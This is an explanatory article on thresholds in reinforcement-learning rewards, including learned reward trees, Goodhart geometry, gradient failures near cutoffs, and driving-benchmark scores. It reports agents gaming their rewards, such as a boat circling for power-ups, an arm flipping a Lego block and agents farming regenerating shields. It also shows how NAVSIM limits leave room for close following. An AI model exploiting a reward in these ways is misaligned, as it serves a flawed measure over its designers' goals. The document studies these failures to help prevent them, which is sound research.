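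However, an agent that settles in a leaf with a moderate reward hasn't necessarily done this calculation. In one RoboCar run by Bewley and Lecue, the car mostly settled in two such leaves. Its visits to the goal leaf, which had the highest value, peaked around episode 700 of 1,000 and then declined. Bewley and Lecue attribute this to the car learning early to avoid two penalised leaves and then exploring too little, so more thorough training might well have led it to the goal.

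The best policy changes if the reward is for entering a region instead of being in it. The RoboCar bonus counts on every step near the goal, so driving in and staying there collects the most. If the car got its 1 point only on the step when it entered, driving in and staying would earn 1 point in total, while shuttling across the edge, one step out and one step in, would earn about 50 points in 100 steps. Skalse and colleagues mention a well-known case from a racing game, in which a boat circled to collect power-ups instead of following the course. The boat got points for picking things up and earned nothing comparable for progress along the course.

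A designer can look for such loops by adding up the reward along any route that brings the agent back to where it started. If the total is positive and higher than the agent would get elsewhere in the same time, repeating the loop is the best policy. Subtracting the entry reward when the agent leaves a region brings the total to zero. Ending the episode on entry also prevents the loop, as in LunarLander.

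Cutoffs on a change between steps need particular care because they ignore the size of the change. Suppose the landing task's penalty for moving away from the runway were replaced with a reward of 1 point for any step that reduces the distance. An agent able to make the manoeuvre could approach in nine small steps, retreat the whole way in one large step, and repeat the cycle, collecting nine points every ten steps without landing.

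Learned trees can pick up rules like this too, since several of the 30 features in the aircraft tasks measure changes. A rule about movement can also be useful. The Chase tree penalised moving away from the other jet, which the judge's formula didn't do directly, and Bewley and colleagues think this may have helped the agent learn.

### Small changes that move the optimum

In the altitude example, a penalty of 56 makes the agent fly at 54.4, but a penalty of 55 makes it fly at 0. The agent loses nearly the same number of points per step on average, 5.2 in the first case and 5 in the second. This sensitivity is a problem for learned trees because the spacing between their leaf values is partly arbitrary. Two trees that fit the labels equally well could put the penalty on different sides of a point where the best policy changes abruptly.

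Xu proves that this pattern is general. If no reward changes by more than $\delta$, the best long-run value of any action changes by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The best policy has no such limit. It changes smoothly if every state has exactly one best action and this remains true for all nearby rewards, but it can jump at a tie, even if it chooses at random among the tied actions. If $m$ tied actions are equally likely, a very small change in the reward can shift $(m-1)/m$ of the probability onto one of them, which is half for two actions and nine-tenths for ten.

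Xu's proofs assume the reward is a continuous function of state and action. A language model has a finite vocabulary and a limited output length, so any reward on its outputs meets this condition. A reward that jumps at a threshold in a real-valued altitude is not continuous, so the results apply to Chase only if altitude takes a finite number of values, as it does inside a computer.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the jump with geometry. It describes each policy by a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state. The achievable lists form a many-sided solid whose corners are policies that never randomise. Return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so a reward function defines a direction, and the best policy is the point of the solid furthest in that direction. That point is a corner, unless there is a tie,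 in which case every point on an edge or face is equally good. Turning the direction slightly usually leaves the same corner furthest, but at some angle a different corner, possibly a distant one, becomes the furthest.

The same picture can be drawn for a reward tree, with one axis per leaf showing the number of steps spent there. The earlier agent could stay in a leaf worth 3 or travel to a leaf worth 10. If the journey takes 14 of its 20 steps, staying earns 20 steps at 3 and going earns 6 steps at 10, so both earn 60. These two policies are corners of the drawing. The agent should go if the better leaf is worth 10.1 and stay if it is worth 9.9. Changing leaf values can only change how many steps the agent spends in each leaf. Policies with the same step counts remain tied whatever the leaves are worth, so only a term from outside the tree can break ties inside a leaf.

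The same geometry explains Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Karwowski and colleagues trained policies on an imperfect reward and tracked their performance on the true one. If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees, moving in the direction of the imperfect reward raises both at first. When training reaches a face of the solid, it must turn to follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

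In Karwowski and colleagues' smallest example, with two states and two actions, the policy "snaps to a different endpoint" once the angle between the two rewards passes a critical size. Across all their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. They drew their rewards at random for grids and other small artificial environments, so this percentage does not estimate how often reward trees fail, although the geometry also holds for trees.

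Xu also shows that a bonus for randomness, known as entropy regularisation, makes the policy change gradually again. Suppose the agent chooses once, at the start, between returns of 60.6 and 60, and the bonus has a strength of 1. It then picks the better option about 65% of the time instead of always, and this share falls towards 50% as the difference between the returns shrinks. The drawback is that the agent often takes the worse option. Near a cutoff, random actions would also add to the noise $s$, which, by the table above, means a wider margin and more violations.

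### Compliance or exploit

An agent that stops at a cutoff may be doing what its designer wants. The test is whether the true objective also changes at that point. In Chase it does, because the true objective includes the altitude penalty. An agent that stays just above 50 is therefore doing what the designer wants, even if it trained on a tree that had learned the same cutoff.

The FoodLava agent that stopped short of the food is the opposite case, since it collected the tree's highest reward for standing somewhere worth nothing under the true objective. A smooth true objective also fails the check. In the example from Skalse and colleagues, a step replaces a bell-shaped curve. The curve has no abrupt change at the step's edge, and an agent that stops there misses the peak.

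A tie doesn't count as hacking under their definition, which requires the reward to rise while the true objective falls. If altitudes of 51 and 300 earn the same reward and the designer would prefer 300, moving from 300 to 51 lowers the true objective without raising the reward. If the reward also includes a fuel cost of a thousandth of a point per unit, flying at 51 earns strictly more while serving the designer worse. The added term turns a harmless simplification into a hackable reward, even though the fuel cost may be genuine.

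Xu formalizes the check by writing the true objective as the reward in use plus a missing part. The agent's policy is worse than it could be if, in some state it reaches, an optimal action under the reward in use would do better on the missing part than the policy does. For a cutoff, the question is whether the designer would value a little more distance from it, given that the agent could have that distance without losing reward.

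The jump in reward has to match the real jump in damage in size as well as location. Suppose a violation in the constructed example really does 10,000 points of damage, but the reward function deducts only 100. With the right margin, 7.8, the agent would violate the limit about 0.005% of the time. Instead it keeps a margin of 4.9 and violates the limit roughly 150 times as often, even though the cutoff is in the right place. When the penalty is only 10, the agent ignores the limit and flies at altitude 0. That is the correct decision if a violation really does no more than 10 points of damage, but if it does 100, the agent is exploiting a penalty that someone set too low.

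## Learning across flat regions and jumps

An agent in training searches for the best policy by comparing the rewards of its attempts. Attempts that fall in the same leaf all get the same reward, so the agent can't tell how to improve until one crosses a cutoff.

### The vanishing gradient

Suppose an agent picks an altitude for each attempt from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. (In the previous section $m$ was a margin, but here it is the altitude at the centre of the distribution.) The agent earns $J$ points if the altitude is at least the cutoff $c$, and nothing otherwise. Its expected reward is $J$ times the chance of clearing the cutoff, $J\,\Phi((m-c)/s)$. This average rises smoothly with $m$ even though the reward itself jumps, because aiming slightly higher makes success slightly more likely. The rate at which it rises is the gradient:

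$$\frac{d}{dm}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{J}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{m-c}{s}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. With a cutoff at 50, $s = 2$ and $J = 100$, the formula gives these values:

| Mean altitude | Standard deviations below the cutoff | Density | Gradient (points per unit) | Chance of clearing the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.399 | 19.9 | 50% |
| 46 | 2 | 0.054 | 2.7 | 2.3% |
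| 42 | 4 | 0.00013 | 0.0067 | 3 in 100,000 |

At four standard deviations from the cutoff, the gradient is about 3,000 times smaller than at the cutoff. Raising the reward from 100 points to 10,000 would increase it only from 0.0067 to 0.67. Trying a wider range of altitudes helps far more. With a mean of 42 and the reward still at 100 points, increasing $s$ from 2 to 8 raises the gradient to 3.0. For any given distance from the cutoff, the gradient is largest when $s$ equals that distance. However, an agent with a wide spread needs a wide margin once it is past the cutoff.

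### Four kinds of learner

The formula gives the true gradient, but a learner has to estimate it or do without it. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, estimates it by multiplying the reward of each attempt by $(a-m)/s^2$, where $a$ is the altitude tried, and averaging the results. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues prove in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) that this kind of estimate is still right on average when the reward jumps. But when the threshold is four standard deviations from the mean, only 3 attempts in 100,000 succeed, and the average depends entirely on them. About 97% of batches of 1,000 attempts contain no success, and the estimate from such a batch is exactly zero. If the reward in the flat region were −100 instead of zero, the estimate would be random noise. Subtracting a typical reward, known as a baseline, removes that noise but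 doesn't supply a direction.

Some simulators can also compute the exact derivative of the reward with respect to the action, which usually gives a much less noisy estimate. But Suh and colleagues point out that the derivative of a step function is zero at every sampled point, even though the average reward has a slope. The resulting estimate is wrong but has zero variance, so a common method of combining the two estimates, which gives more weight to the less variable one, would give it all the weight.

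Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, propose a test for this situation. If the rewards in a batch vary a lot but the derivatives hardly vary, there is probably a jump between the samples, and the method uses the sampled estimate instead. The test can't detect a jump when the whole batch lies on one side of it. On standard robotics tasks, Onoda and colleagues got strong results without any test for jumps by weighting the estimates carefully at each timestep, so the problem may matter little there. But in robotics the derivative is informative between the jumps caused by contact and friction, whereas a reward tree has no stretches where it is informative.

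A slope inside the regions can make matters worse. Kohring, Pieroth and Bichler (2023), in *Enabling First-Order Gradient-Based Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Markets*, give the example of a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. The derivative of the bidder's profit is 0 for a losing bid and −1 for a winning one. It is never positive, so learners trained on it soon bid zero every time. An aircraft trained on such derivatives would descend to reduce a fuel penalty of a thousandth of a point per unit of altitude, even through a cutoff with a penalty of 100. Kohring and colleagues avoid the problem by smoothing the auction, much as a soft split smooths a tree.

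Planners need no derivative because they compare whole sequences of actions. For each decision, the planner used by Bewley and colleagues runs ten rounds. In each round it draws 20 candidate sequences from a normal distribution, predicts their rewards with a learned model of the aircraft, and moves the distribution halfway towards the best five. If all 20 candidates spend the same time in the same leaves, they tie and the choice of the best five is arbitrary. If one candidate reaches a better leaf, it ranks first, whether the jump is 1 point or 100, and the next round searches closer to it. But if each candidate has a 3 in 100,000 chance of crossing into a better leaf, at least one of the 200 would do so in only 0.6% of decisions.

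The fourth kind of learner estimates a value function, which gives the return the agent can expect after each action. Suppose entering a leaf pays 10 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. Once the agent has found the leaf, the learner can value the action that enters it at 10, the action before that at 9, and the one before that at 8.1. The values then rise towards the leaf even where the reward is flat, but only if the learner assumes that the agent will go on to enter the leaf.

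In *The problem with DDPG*, Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019) show that learning can fail when that assumption does not hold. DDPG is a widely used method with two neural networks. The critic estimates the value of each action, and the actor chooses actions and shifts them in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. The test was a trivial task in which the agent started at position 0 and earned a reward for any step to the left. Even with one action in ten chosen at random, about 1% of 10,000 runs were still failing after 100,000 steps.

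In the failed runs, the actor had drifted to always moving right before it could learn from a reward. Random actions kept finding the reward, and the critic correctly gave a high value to steps that immediately crossed the cutoff. It valued everything else at about zero, because an actor that always moves right never collects a later reward. The critic was therefore nearly piecewise constant, with no useful slope at the action the actor was choosing. When Matheron and colleagues switched to training on ideal examples after 20,000 steps, the failed runs did not recover.

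Every run that happened to find the reward in its first 50 steps succeeded, compared with 87% of those that hadn't found it after 1,600. The overall failure rate was only 1% because neural networks tend to smooth out a step, which usually leaves enough slope for the actor to recover. The success rate quickly reached 100% when the researchers had the learner sample 100 actions and move the actor towards the one with the highest critic value. Soft actor-critic, which keeps its actions random, also solved the task.

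### Zero collapse

A learner can also find a jump, improve for a while and then lose it. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, studied this in a simulated advertising market. In each episode, an agent bids in five first-price auctions against a rival who always bids 5. The higher bidder wins and pays its bid, the loser pays nothing, and ties are broken at random. At the end of the episode, the agent receives payment for the slots it has won, which is 10 points per slot in the researchers' example. The best strategy in that example is to bid just above 5 every time, which earns almost 25 points.

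In a single auction, a bid of 7 makes a profit of 3 and a bid of 5.01 makes 4.99, but a bid of 4.99 makes nothing. The agent's bids start with an average of 10, where a win roughly breaks even, and a standard deviation of 0.5. Lower bids earn more at first, so training correctly moves the agent towards the cutoff. Just below the most profitable bid, the payoff drops to zero and stays flat, and one noisy update can move nearly all the bids into this region. If the payoff instead fell gradually on both sides of its peak, overshooting would reduce the reward only slightly and the next batch would correct it.

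Suppose an update takes the average bid from 6 to 3 while the standard deviation stays at 0.5. The average is then four standard deviations below the cutoff. Each epoch (one round of training) contains 250 bids, so fewer than 1% of epochs would include a win, and 500 epochs would yield about four wins. Without a baseline, an epoch with no wins doesn't change the policy. The researchers allowed the standard deviation to shrink to about 0.1, so even an average bid of 4.6 could be four standard deviations below the cutoff.

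Kumar and colleagues tested REINFORCE with and without a baseline, and an actor-critic whose critic estimates the value of each state. Each learner had three runs at each of three fixed step sizes. In each version of REINFORCE, five of the nine runs improved and then collapsed to near zero, three never earned a meaningful reward, and one stayed low. All three actor-critic runs at the middle step size improved substantially and then collapsed, and all three at the largest step size also collapsed. At the smallest step size, the actor-critic was still improving slowly when training stopped after 500 epochs, so those runs don't show whether it would have stayed stable near the cutoff.

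They then tried two main remedies. One rescales each update so that it never moves the network's parameters more than a set distance. The other replaces the network's final output function, ReLU, with softplus. ReLU outputs zero for all negative inputs and so has no slope there, while softplus is a smooth curve that always has some slope. The table shows how many of nine runs averaged at least 5 points over their last 100 epochs.

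| Training | REINFORCE | REINFORCE with baseline | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed step size, ReLU | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Limited updates, ReLU | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Fixed step size, softplus | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Limited updates, softplus | 9 | 8 | 4 |

Five points is a lenient standard when the maximum is 25, although REINFORCE with both remedies reached about 20 at the two larger settings. The rows also differ in step sizes and length of training, so the last row isn't evidence that softplus harmed the actor-critic. Part of softplus's benefit may come from the way it changes how far each update moves the bids. In longer runs with softplus and fixed step sizes, the actor-critic did well at the smallest step size but collapsed in every run at the two larger ones.

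The baseline helped in a narrower range of cases. With softplus and a fixed step size, it made REINFORCE's reward much steadier, because losing bids then count as worse than average and the update moves away from them. This stops working once all the bids lose. Initialisation also mattered, since 23 of 27 runs with ordinary random initialisation earned exactly zero in every epoch. Starting the bids at 10 prevents that failure but not the later collapse.

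Smaller policy updates can't fix a critic that ranks outcomes in the wrong order. In one actor-critic run shortly before its collapse, the researchers compared the critic's values with accurate estimates in a state with two auctions left. Losing the current auction was actually worth about 10 points, from a slot already won, and winning it with a bid just above 5 was worth about 15. The critic's values implied 0 for losing and −5 for winning. They left out almost all later rewards, including payments already earned, so the two outcomes differed only by the immediate cost of winning, and the actor was learning to lose. The researchers checked only one state in one run, but the error explains why some actor-critic runs collapsed even with limited updates.

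The researchers suggest trying PPO, which limits changes to the action probabilities rather than to the parameters. Earlier evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. *Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry and colleagues, 2022) mapped how average return changes with a policy network's parameters in 27 standard environments, and found sharp drops along the direction of training in many of them. The team restarted training from 12 points near such drops and 12 elsewhere. At one setting, the actor-critic method A2C lost 7.0% of its reward near the drops and gained 4.4% elsewhere. PPO's reward never changed by more than 0.4% on average, near a drop or elsewhere, so it may have avoided the drops partly by hardly changing its policy.

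Auctions don't always cause this collapse. In *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*, Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues (2026) investigate why gradient learners usually end up close to the bids that game theory predicts. The rivals' valuations in their auctions are random, so a slightly higher bid wins slightly more often, which spreads the single large jump over many small ones. Their learners also use the expected profit of every possible bid, including bids they rarely make, so they can't run out of informative samples. The collapse rates in *Zero Collapse* are specific to its design, which has a fixed rival, sampled bids and only three runs per setting.

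### Failure to explore, or exploit

An agent that can't detect the next jump tends to settle in the first region that gives a reward. Suppose it is in a leaf worth 3 points, and a leaf worth 10 begins four standard deviations above its average altitude, with $s = 2$. The gradient towards the better leaf is about 0.0005 points per unit. A fuel penalty of 0.001 points per unit is twice as strong in the other direction, so the agent moves away from the better leaf. The agent has never compared the two leaves, though an observer may think it found a loophole and chose to stay there.

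A designer can distinguish a training failure from a reward exploit by taking a trajectory that does what the designer wants, from a human pilot or a hand-written controller, and scoring it with the same reward function. If it earns more than the agent does, training has failed to find a better policy that was available. If the agent earns more while doing worse on the true objective, it is exploiting the reward. The comparison has to cover whole trajectories, because low rewards on the way to a better leaf may outweigh the gain from reaching it. For the RoboCar agent that settled in two moderate leaves, someone could steer the car to the goal and add up the tree's rewards along the way.

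Retraining is weaker evidence. An agent placed in the better leaf may leave it because the reward favours leaving or because the learner is faulty, and the bidding agents abandoned profitable bids because their learner was faulty. Agreement between runs doesn't rule out a faulty learner, since all three runs collapsed at several settings in *Zero Collapse*.

If the scores point to a training failure, the training records help identify the cause. An agent that never visited the better leaf needs to explore more, while one that kept visiting it without learning from it, like the DDPG agents, needs a different learning method. The RoboCar agent had found the goal leaf at least some of the time. The DDPG fault is an unlikely explanation for its failure, because it trained with soft actor-critic, the method that solved Matheron and colleagues' task.

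Poor exploration can also hide an exploit. In the earlier example with a penalty of only 10, the best policy is to fly at altitude 0. But a learner that follows the true gradient from any altitude above about 47.6 settles at 52.4, where it appears to respect the limit. If it starts lower, it descends to the ground.

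## What agents did in control tasks

The experiments with learned reward trees are early. Bewley and Lecue tested four small tasks, and Bewley and colleagues followed with the three aircraft tasks in the same year. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023), Kalra and Brown then tried trees with soft splits, which blend the two sides of a cutoff gradually instead of switching between them. In one task, the agents kept close to a cutoff and did what the designer wanted. In the others, problems came from regions that covered too much, cutoffs that shouldn't have been there, and a missing cutoff.

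### Chase: flying just above the limit

Bewley and colleagues took the best of their ten Chase reward trees and recorded 500 flights by agents rewarded only by that tree. The agents flew just above altitude 50 and dropped below it in eight flights (1.6%). The rate was similar during training, when four of 200 flights (2%) entered the tree's leaf for altitudes below 50.

These agents were complying with the judge's formula, because it has the same cutoff. Their scores support this, since they had a slightly higher median return on it than agents that planned with the formula itself.

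The eight violations are harder to classify, because an agent may cross the limit either because it flies badly or because the tree doesn't penalise the crossing. The training flight described earlier was probably bad flying, because its reward fell sharply when the jet sank below 50. However, if leaf 16 did need another split at altitude 50, as Bewley and colleagues suspect, an aircraft in that leaf could sink below the limit without losing any reward. They don't say how many of the eight flights crossed the limit in that leaf.

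Agents did worse with a tree grown by the variance criterion. Its altitude cutoff seemed slightly misplaced, and agents that flew low often failed to close the distance to the other jet. The close flying therefore came from the tree with the better cutoff, and a reviewer who saw only the small margins could easily have blamed the wrong tree.

### FoodLava and LunarLander: regions drawn too large

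The FoodLava maze is a square 10 units on each side, with two walls and food in one corner. In one experiment by Bewley and Lecue, one of them rated pairs of videos while the agent trained. The budget was 600 labels, about an hour of work by their estimate. After 100 episodes they stopped updating the tree, and the agent trained on it for another 300.

The agent soon earned a high learned reward, but its true reward gradually fell once the tree was frozen. The leaf with the highest reward extended beyond the food, and the agent sometimes stopped inside the leaf before it reached the food. The reward was the same everywhere in the leaf, so the agent gained nothing by going further, and the discount factor of 0.99 favoured entering it as early as possible.

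LunarLander failed in a similar way, except that the high-reward leaf covered too wide a range of speeds instead of positions. The tree gave a high reward for a height close to zero, whatever the vertical speed. The craft kept descending fast as it approached the ground, and the simulator counted the impact as a crash. Because the researchers had stopped episodes from ending early, a craft that came down sooner could also spend more of its 300 steps in the high-reward leaf, which may have encouraged the fast descent.

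Bewley and Lecue concluded that they had fixed both trees too early. They ran each task again with the same number of labels spread over more of training. They added labels in batches after every ten episodes, and the batches grew with the number of trajectories collected. The last column of the table is derived from their formula for batch size.

| Run | Episodes with labelling | Episodes on the fixed tree | Labels after episode 100 |
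|---|---|---|---|
| FoodLava, first | 100 | 300 | 0 |
| FoodLava, second | 300 | 100 | about 530 |
| LunarLander, first | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| LunarLander, second | 190 | 10 | about 430 |

In the second runs, the person could watch the agent stop short or crash, and mark those trajectories down. The new FoodLava tree had a much smaller highest-reward region that lay inside the food, and the agent reliably entered it. The new LunarLander tree rewarded a slow descent and penalised downward speeds above 0.55. The craft slowed gradually as it came down and landed more softly. In both tasks, the agent's true score almost matched that of an agent trained on the original reward.

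The speed cutoff only approximates the simulator's rule for telling a landing from a crash. The simulator analyses the forces on the craft, which are not among the eight features in the state, so a tree has to use the features it has, such as speed. Some landings slower than 0.55 might still count as crashes, for example if the craft is tilted.

The improvement is encouraging, but each task had only one run of each kind, and the rater had already seen how the first run failed. The LunarLander comparison is especially weak. Bewley and Lecue saw no sign of a decline in the second run, but the agent trained on the fixed tree for only ten episodes, compared with 100 in the first run, which left little time for an exploit to develop. The second FoodLava run was a fairer test because it had 100 episodes on the fixed tree.

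Fixing the tree early doesn't always produce a loose region. Bewley and Lecue also fixed it after 100 FoodLava episodes when a program with access to the true reward did the labelling. They examined one of those five runs, picked at random, and its food region began almost exactly where the food did. But accurate labels don't guarantee a tight region. When the same program labelled a fixed set of old trajectories, the top leaf was too tall, and some agents ended up just below the food.

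A likely explanation is that the algorithm can put the edge in the right place only if some labels compare a trajectory that stops short with one that goes all the way. An agent that trains on a loose region produces many trajectories that stop short, so labelling its latest attempts supplies the missing comparisons. The later aircraft experiments used this approach, with new labels and a new tree after each of the 200 episodes.

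### RoboCar: cutoffs that shouldn't have been there

The RoboCar tree from the survey of 62 people had sensible rules near the goal, giving the highest reward within 1.16 units and a smaller positive reward within 5.84. Further out, it had the two false rules described earlier. It penalised the car for leaving a corridor around its starting line, between −1.64 and 1.68 on the map's vertical axis, and for facing the goal while inside the corridor.

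Some of the resulting drives reached the goal, but in others the car stayed near the starting line. Bewley and Lecue compared episodes 950 and 975 of the 1,000 in training. In episode 950, the car collected the rewards for being close to the goal, while in episode 975 it drove straight ahead the whole time with the goal behind it. Both episodes were in the top 10% by learned reward.

The second car didn't turn round because, under the tree's rules, every route back began with a loss. It started in a leaf with a positive reward and could stay there by driving straight on. To reach the goal, it would have had to turn towards it while still more than 5.84 units away, which the tree penalised, and a wide turn could also have taken it out of the corridor. The later gain near the goal might still have outweighed the loss, so the agent may not have found the optimal policy under the tree, but the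 tree clearly rated a useless drive among the best.

Bewley and Lecue blame the corridor rule on the car's fixed starting direction, which made straight drives common among the successful ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because when a program with the true reward labelled the same set of drives in another experiment, the resulting agents did as well as agents trained on the original reward. The human labels or the way the researchers chose pairs to label must also have contributed. The program labelled pairs in ten rounds, and after each round the algorithm picked new pairs, favouring drives that looked promising or uncertain. The human survey ran online for a week without these updates, so people rated random pairs. Bewley and Lecue say updates would probably have improved the results.

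The false rules also didn't appear when the data came from the agent's own drives. In the one such run that Bewley and Lecue examined, again with the program as judge, the final tree rewarded the car for being near the goal and for facing it, almost symmetrically on both sides. They expect a human judge to benefit in the same way, since a person who sees the car drive off in the wrong direction can mark it down, but they didn't test this in RoboCar.

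### CartPole: a missing cutoff

In CartPole, an agent moves a cart along a track to keep a pole balanced on top of it. Kalra and Brown gave each step 1 point if the pole was within 12 degrees of upright and the cart was within 2.4 units of the centre, and 0 otherwise. They used a program to compare trajectories by this rule and trained a small tree on the resulting labels.

The tree had three splits and four leaves. Each split passes a weighted sum of the cart's position and the pole's angle through a sigmoid, which gives the share of the state that goes to each branch. Because these shares change smoothly, gradient descent can train the whole tree at once. After training, the reward can be either a blend of all four leaves' values or the value of the most likely leaf.

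The training data came from an agent that acted at random for 200 steps per trajectory. Under random actions, the pole falls long before the cart reaches the edge of the permitted range at 2.4 units, so the cart's position hardly ever affected which trajectory was better. The finished tree rewarded small pole angles but had no clear boundary at 2.4 units.

Agents trained on this tree did very well from the usual starting position near the centre. Kalra and Brown then started the cart between 2.35 and 2.45 units from the centre, at the edge of the range. The table shows true scores out of 200, averaged over ten training runs.

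| Reward used in training | Start near the centre | Start at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, blend of leaves | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Tree, most likely leaf | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

When they started from the edge, agents trained on the learned rewards still balanced the pole but let the cart leave the permitted range. The neural network had the same problem. Its average of 20.7 is higher only because a few runs did much better than the rest, and the average of the middle half of runs was 8.8. So the tree structure didn't cause the failure. Any model trained on these labels would have had little basis for rewarding agents that kept the cart in range.

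Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment because tests from the normal start show no sign of it. The usual version of CartPole would hide the problem even better. It ends the episode when the cart leaves the track, so the agent has a reason to stay on it even if the reward function doesn't include position. The researchers removed this rule because it would have leaked information about the true reward.

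The CartPole agents left the track, but they would have earned about the same learned reward by staying on it and balancing the pole, as the designer wanted. Because leaving brought them no extra reward, they weren't exploiting a loophole in the strict sense.

Kalra and Brown found related faults in two Atari games, where the splits respond to patterns in the screen image instead of single features. In Beam Rider, the player shoots enemy ships. The tree gave a reward of 1 when a shot seemed about to hit, but 0 just after a hit, when the screen flashes yellow. It also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, so the tree had probably put both events in the same region. Agents moved to one side of the screen, stayed alive and never fired. Agents trained on a neural-network reward did this too.

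The Breakout tree rewarded screens with many bricks missing, whereas the game awards points for each brick the ball hits. This did little visible harm, because an agent has to hit bricks to make them disappear. But a reward for missing bricks continues on every step after the bricks have gone, so an agent could in principle clear part of the wall and then keep collecting reward just by keeping the ball in play.

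### Cutoffs in hand-written rewards

Hand-written rewards can have the same gaps. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes one reward for this task, which was based on the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching the block. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised its bottom face, instead of lifting the block onto the blue one.

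The Lego reward, like the first LunarLander tree, lacked a necessary test. The tree didn't check the craft's speed, and the Lego reward didn't check which way up the block was. The agent didn't stop just past a cutoff here, and the reward for height may not have contained one. Krakovna and colleagues list two conditions that would have helped: the top face should be above the bottom face, and the bottom face should line up with the top of the blue block. They also warn that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss, so a reward that has worked so far may fail when the algorithm improves.

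Reward functions for simulated walking robots often include a cutoff for posture. In Hopper, a standard task with a one-legged robot, the reward consists of a bonus for staying "healthy", a bonus for forward speed and a small penalty for large torques. *PROF* (2025), which uses a language model to write reward code, describes the robot as unhealthy if its height falls below 0.7, with no upper limit. The healthy bonus is the same at 0.71 as at any greater height, so a crouching robot loses reward only if the crouch slows it down or makes it fall.

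Falling ends the episode in this version. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) contrasts it with a version of Hopper in which a fallen robot earns nothing but the episode continues, by default up to 1,000 steps. The paper notes that this makes rewards effectively sparser. An untrained agent can spend most of an episode on the floor, where it earns zero whatever it tries and so has little to learn from. The two versions can therefore be quite different to learn, even though they define falling similarly.

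In *Eureka* (2023), another method in which a language model writes reward functions, a running humanoid may have settled just inside a posture limit. The reward code replaced the entire reward with a fixed penalty whenever the robot wasn't upright. After training, a person reported that the legs were alternating as intended, "but the torso is very low". This is consistent with the robot staying barely within the limit, but the reward for speed could also have caused the low torso, and the person didn't say how close the robot was to the cutoff. In response, the language model proposed a larger penalty for a low torso and a reward for keeping a certain height. Both would make posture affect the reward inside the permitted range as well as at its edge.

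A success radius is safer if the reward still increases toward the goal inside it. RoboCar's original reward gives the car 1 point for each step within 2 units of the goal, and deducts 0.05 points per unit of distance from the goal. Away from obstacles, the car earns about −0.10 per step just outside the radius, 0.90 just inside it and 1.00 at the goal. Most of the gain comes from crossing the radius, but the last 0.10 is enough to make driving all the way to the goal the best policy. The tree from the survey gave the same reward throughout its top leaf, so a car 1.15 units away earned as much as a car at the goal.

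Some famous examples of reward hacking exploit repeatable rewards rather than thresholds. One is the circling boat mentioned earlier, from the game CoastRunners. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, reports that the boat's average score was 20% higher than that of human players. It also describes agents in the strategy game StarCraft II that earned reward for damaging enemy units. Some of these units have shields that recover over time, so the agents avoided destroying them, waited for the shields to recover and damaged them again. In both games, the agents could repeat the rewarded event indefinitely, so moving a cutoff wouldn't have helped.

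## Cutoffs in driving rewards

A self-driving car has to stay on the road, keep clear of other traffic and avoid braking violently. Designers usually turn each requirement into a test with a limit. These tests appear in the rewards researchers write for training and in benchmark scores, which were first used to compare driving programs and now also serve as rewards.

### The NAVSIM score

NAVSIM is a benchmark built from recordings of real traffic. A planner, the program that decides where the car goes, receives sensor data from one moment and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then drives the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), the test set has about 12,000 such scenes, and each simulation produces one state every tenth of a second. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the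 Target*, give the score for a scene as

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}.$$

$EP$ measures progress along the route relative to a rule-based reference planner and is limited to between 0 and 1. It is the only term that changes gradually. The others are pass/fail, except that hitting a static object earns half credit for $NC$. The limits below come from Zhu and colleagues and from *iPad* (2025), a paper about another planner.

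| Term | Condition for full marks | What a driver can do at no cost |
|---|---|---|
| $NC$, collisions | The car causes no collision | Pass a cyclist with 1 cm to spare |
| $DAC$, drivable area | All four corners stay on the drivable surface | Cut a bend right at the kerb |
| $TTC$, time to collision | At its current speed and heading, the car is never less than 1 second from a collision | Approach the car ahead at 5 m/s until the gap is 5 m |
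| $C$, comfort | Braking stays below 4.05 m/s², acceleration below 2.40 m/s² and jerk below 8.37 m/s³, with further limits on turning | Pull away at 2.39 m/s² |

(Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Jerk along the direction of travel has its own limit of 4.13 m/s³.)

The driver makes more progress at these limits. A car that pulls away from rest at nearly 2.40 m/s² covers about 19 m in four seconds, and one that accelerates half as hard covers less than 10 m. If the reference planner covers 20 m, the harder start adds 0.2 to the score. The time-to-collision test also allows close following, because a car that matches the speed of the one ahead isn't on course to hit it, however small the gap.

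The formula contains no speed limit, so it doesn't penalize speeding, though speeding adds no reward once the car has matched the reference planner's distance. Some training rewards use a speed range instead. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 reward whose speed term is $(v-40)/40$ for speeds $v$ between 40 and 80 km/h, which makes the term highest at 80 km/h regardless of the weather.

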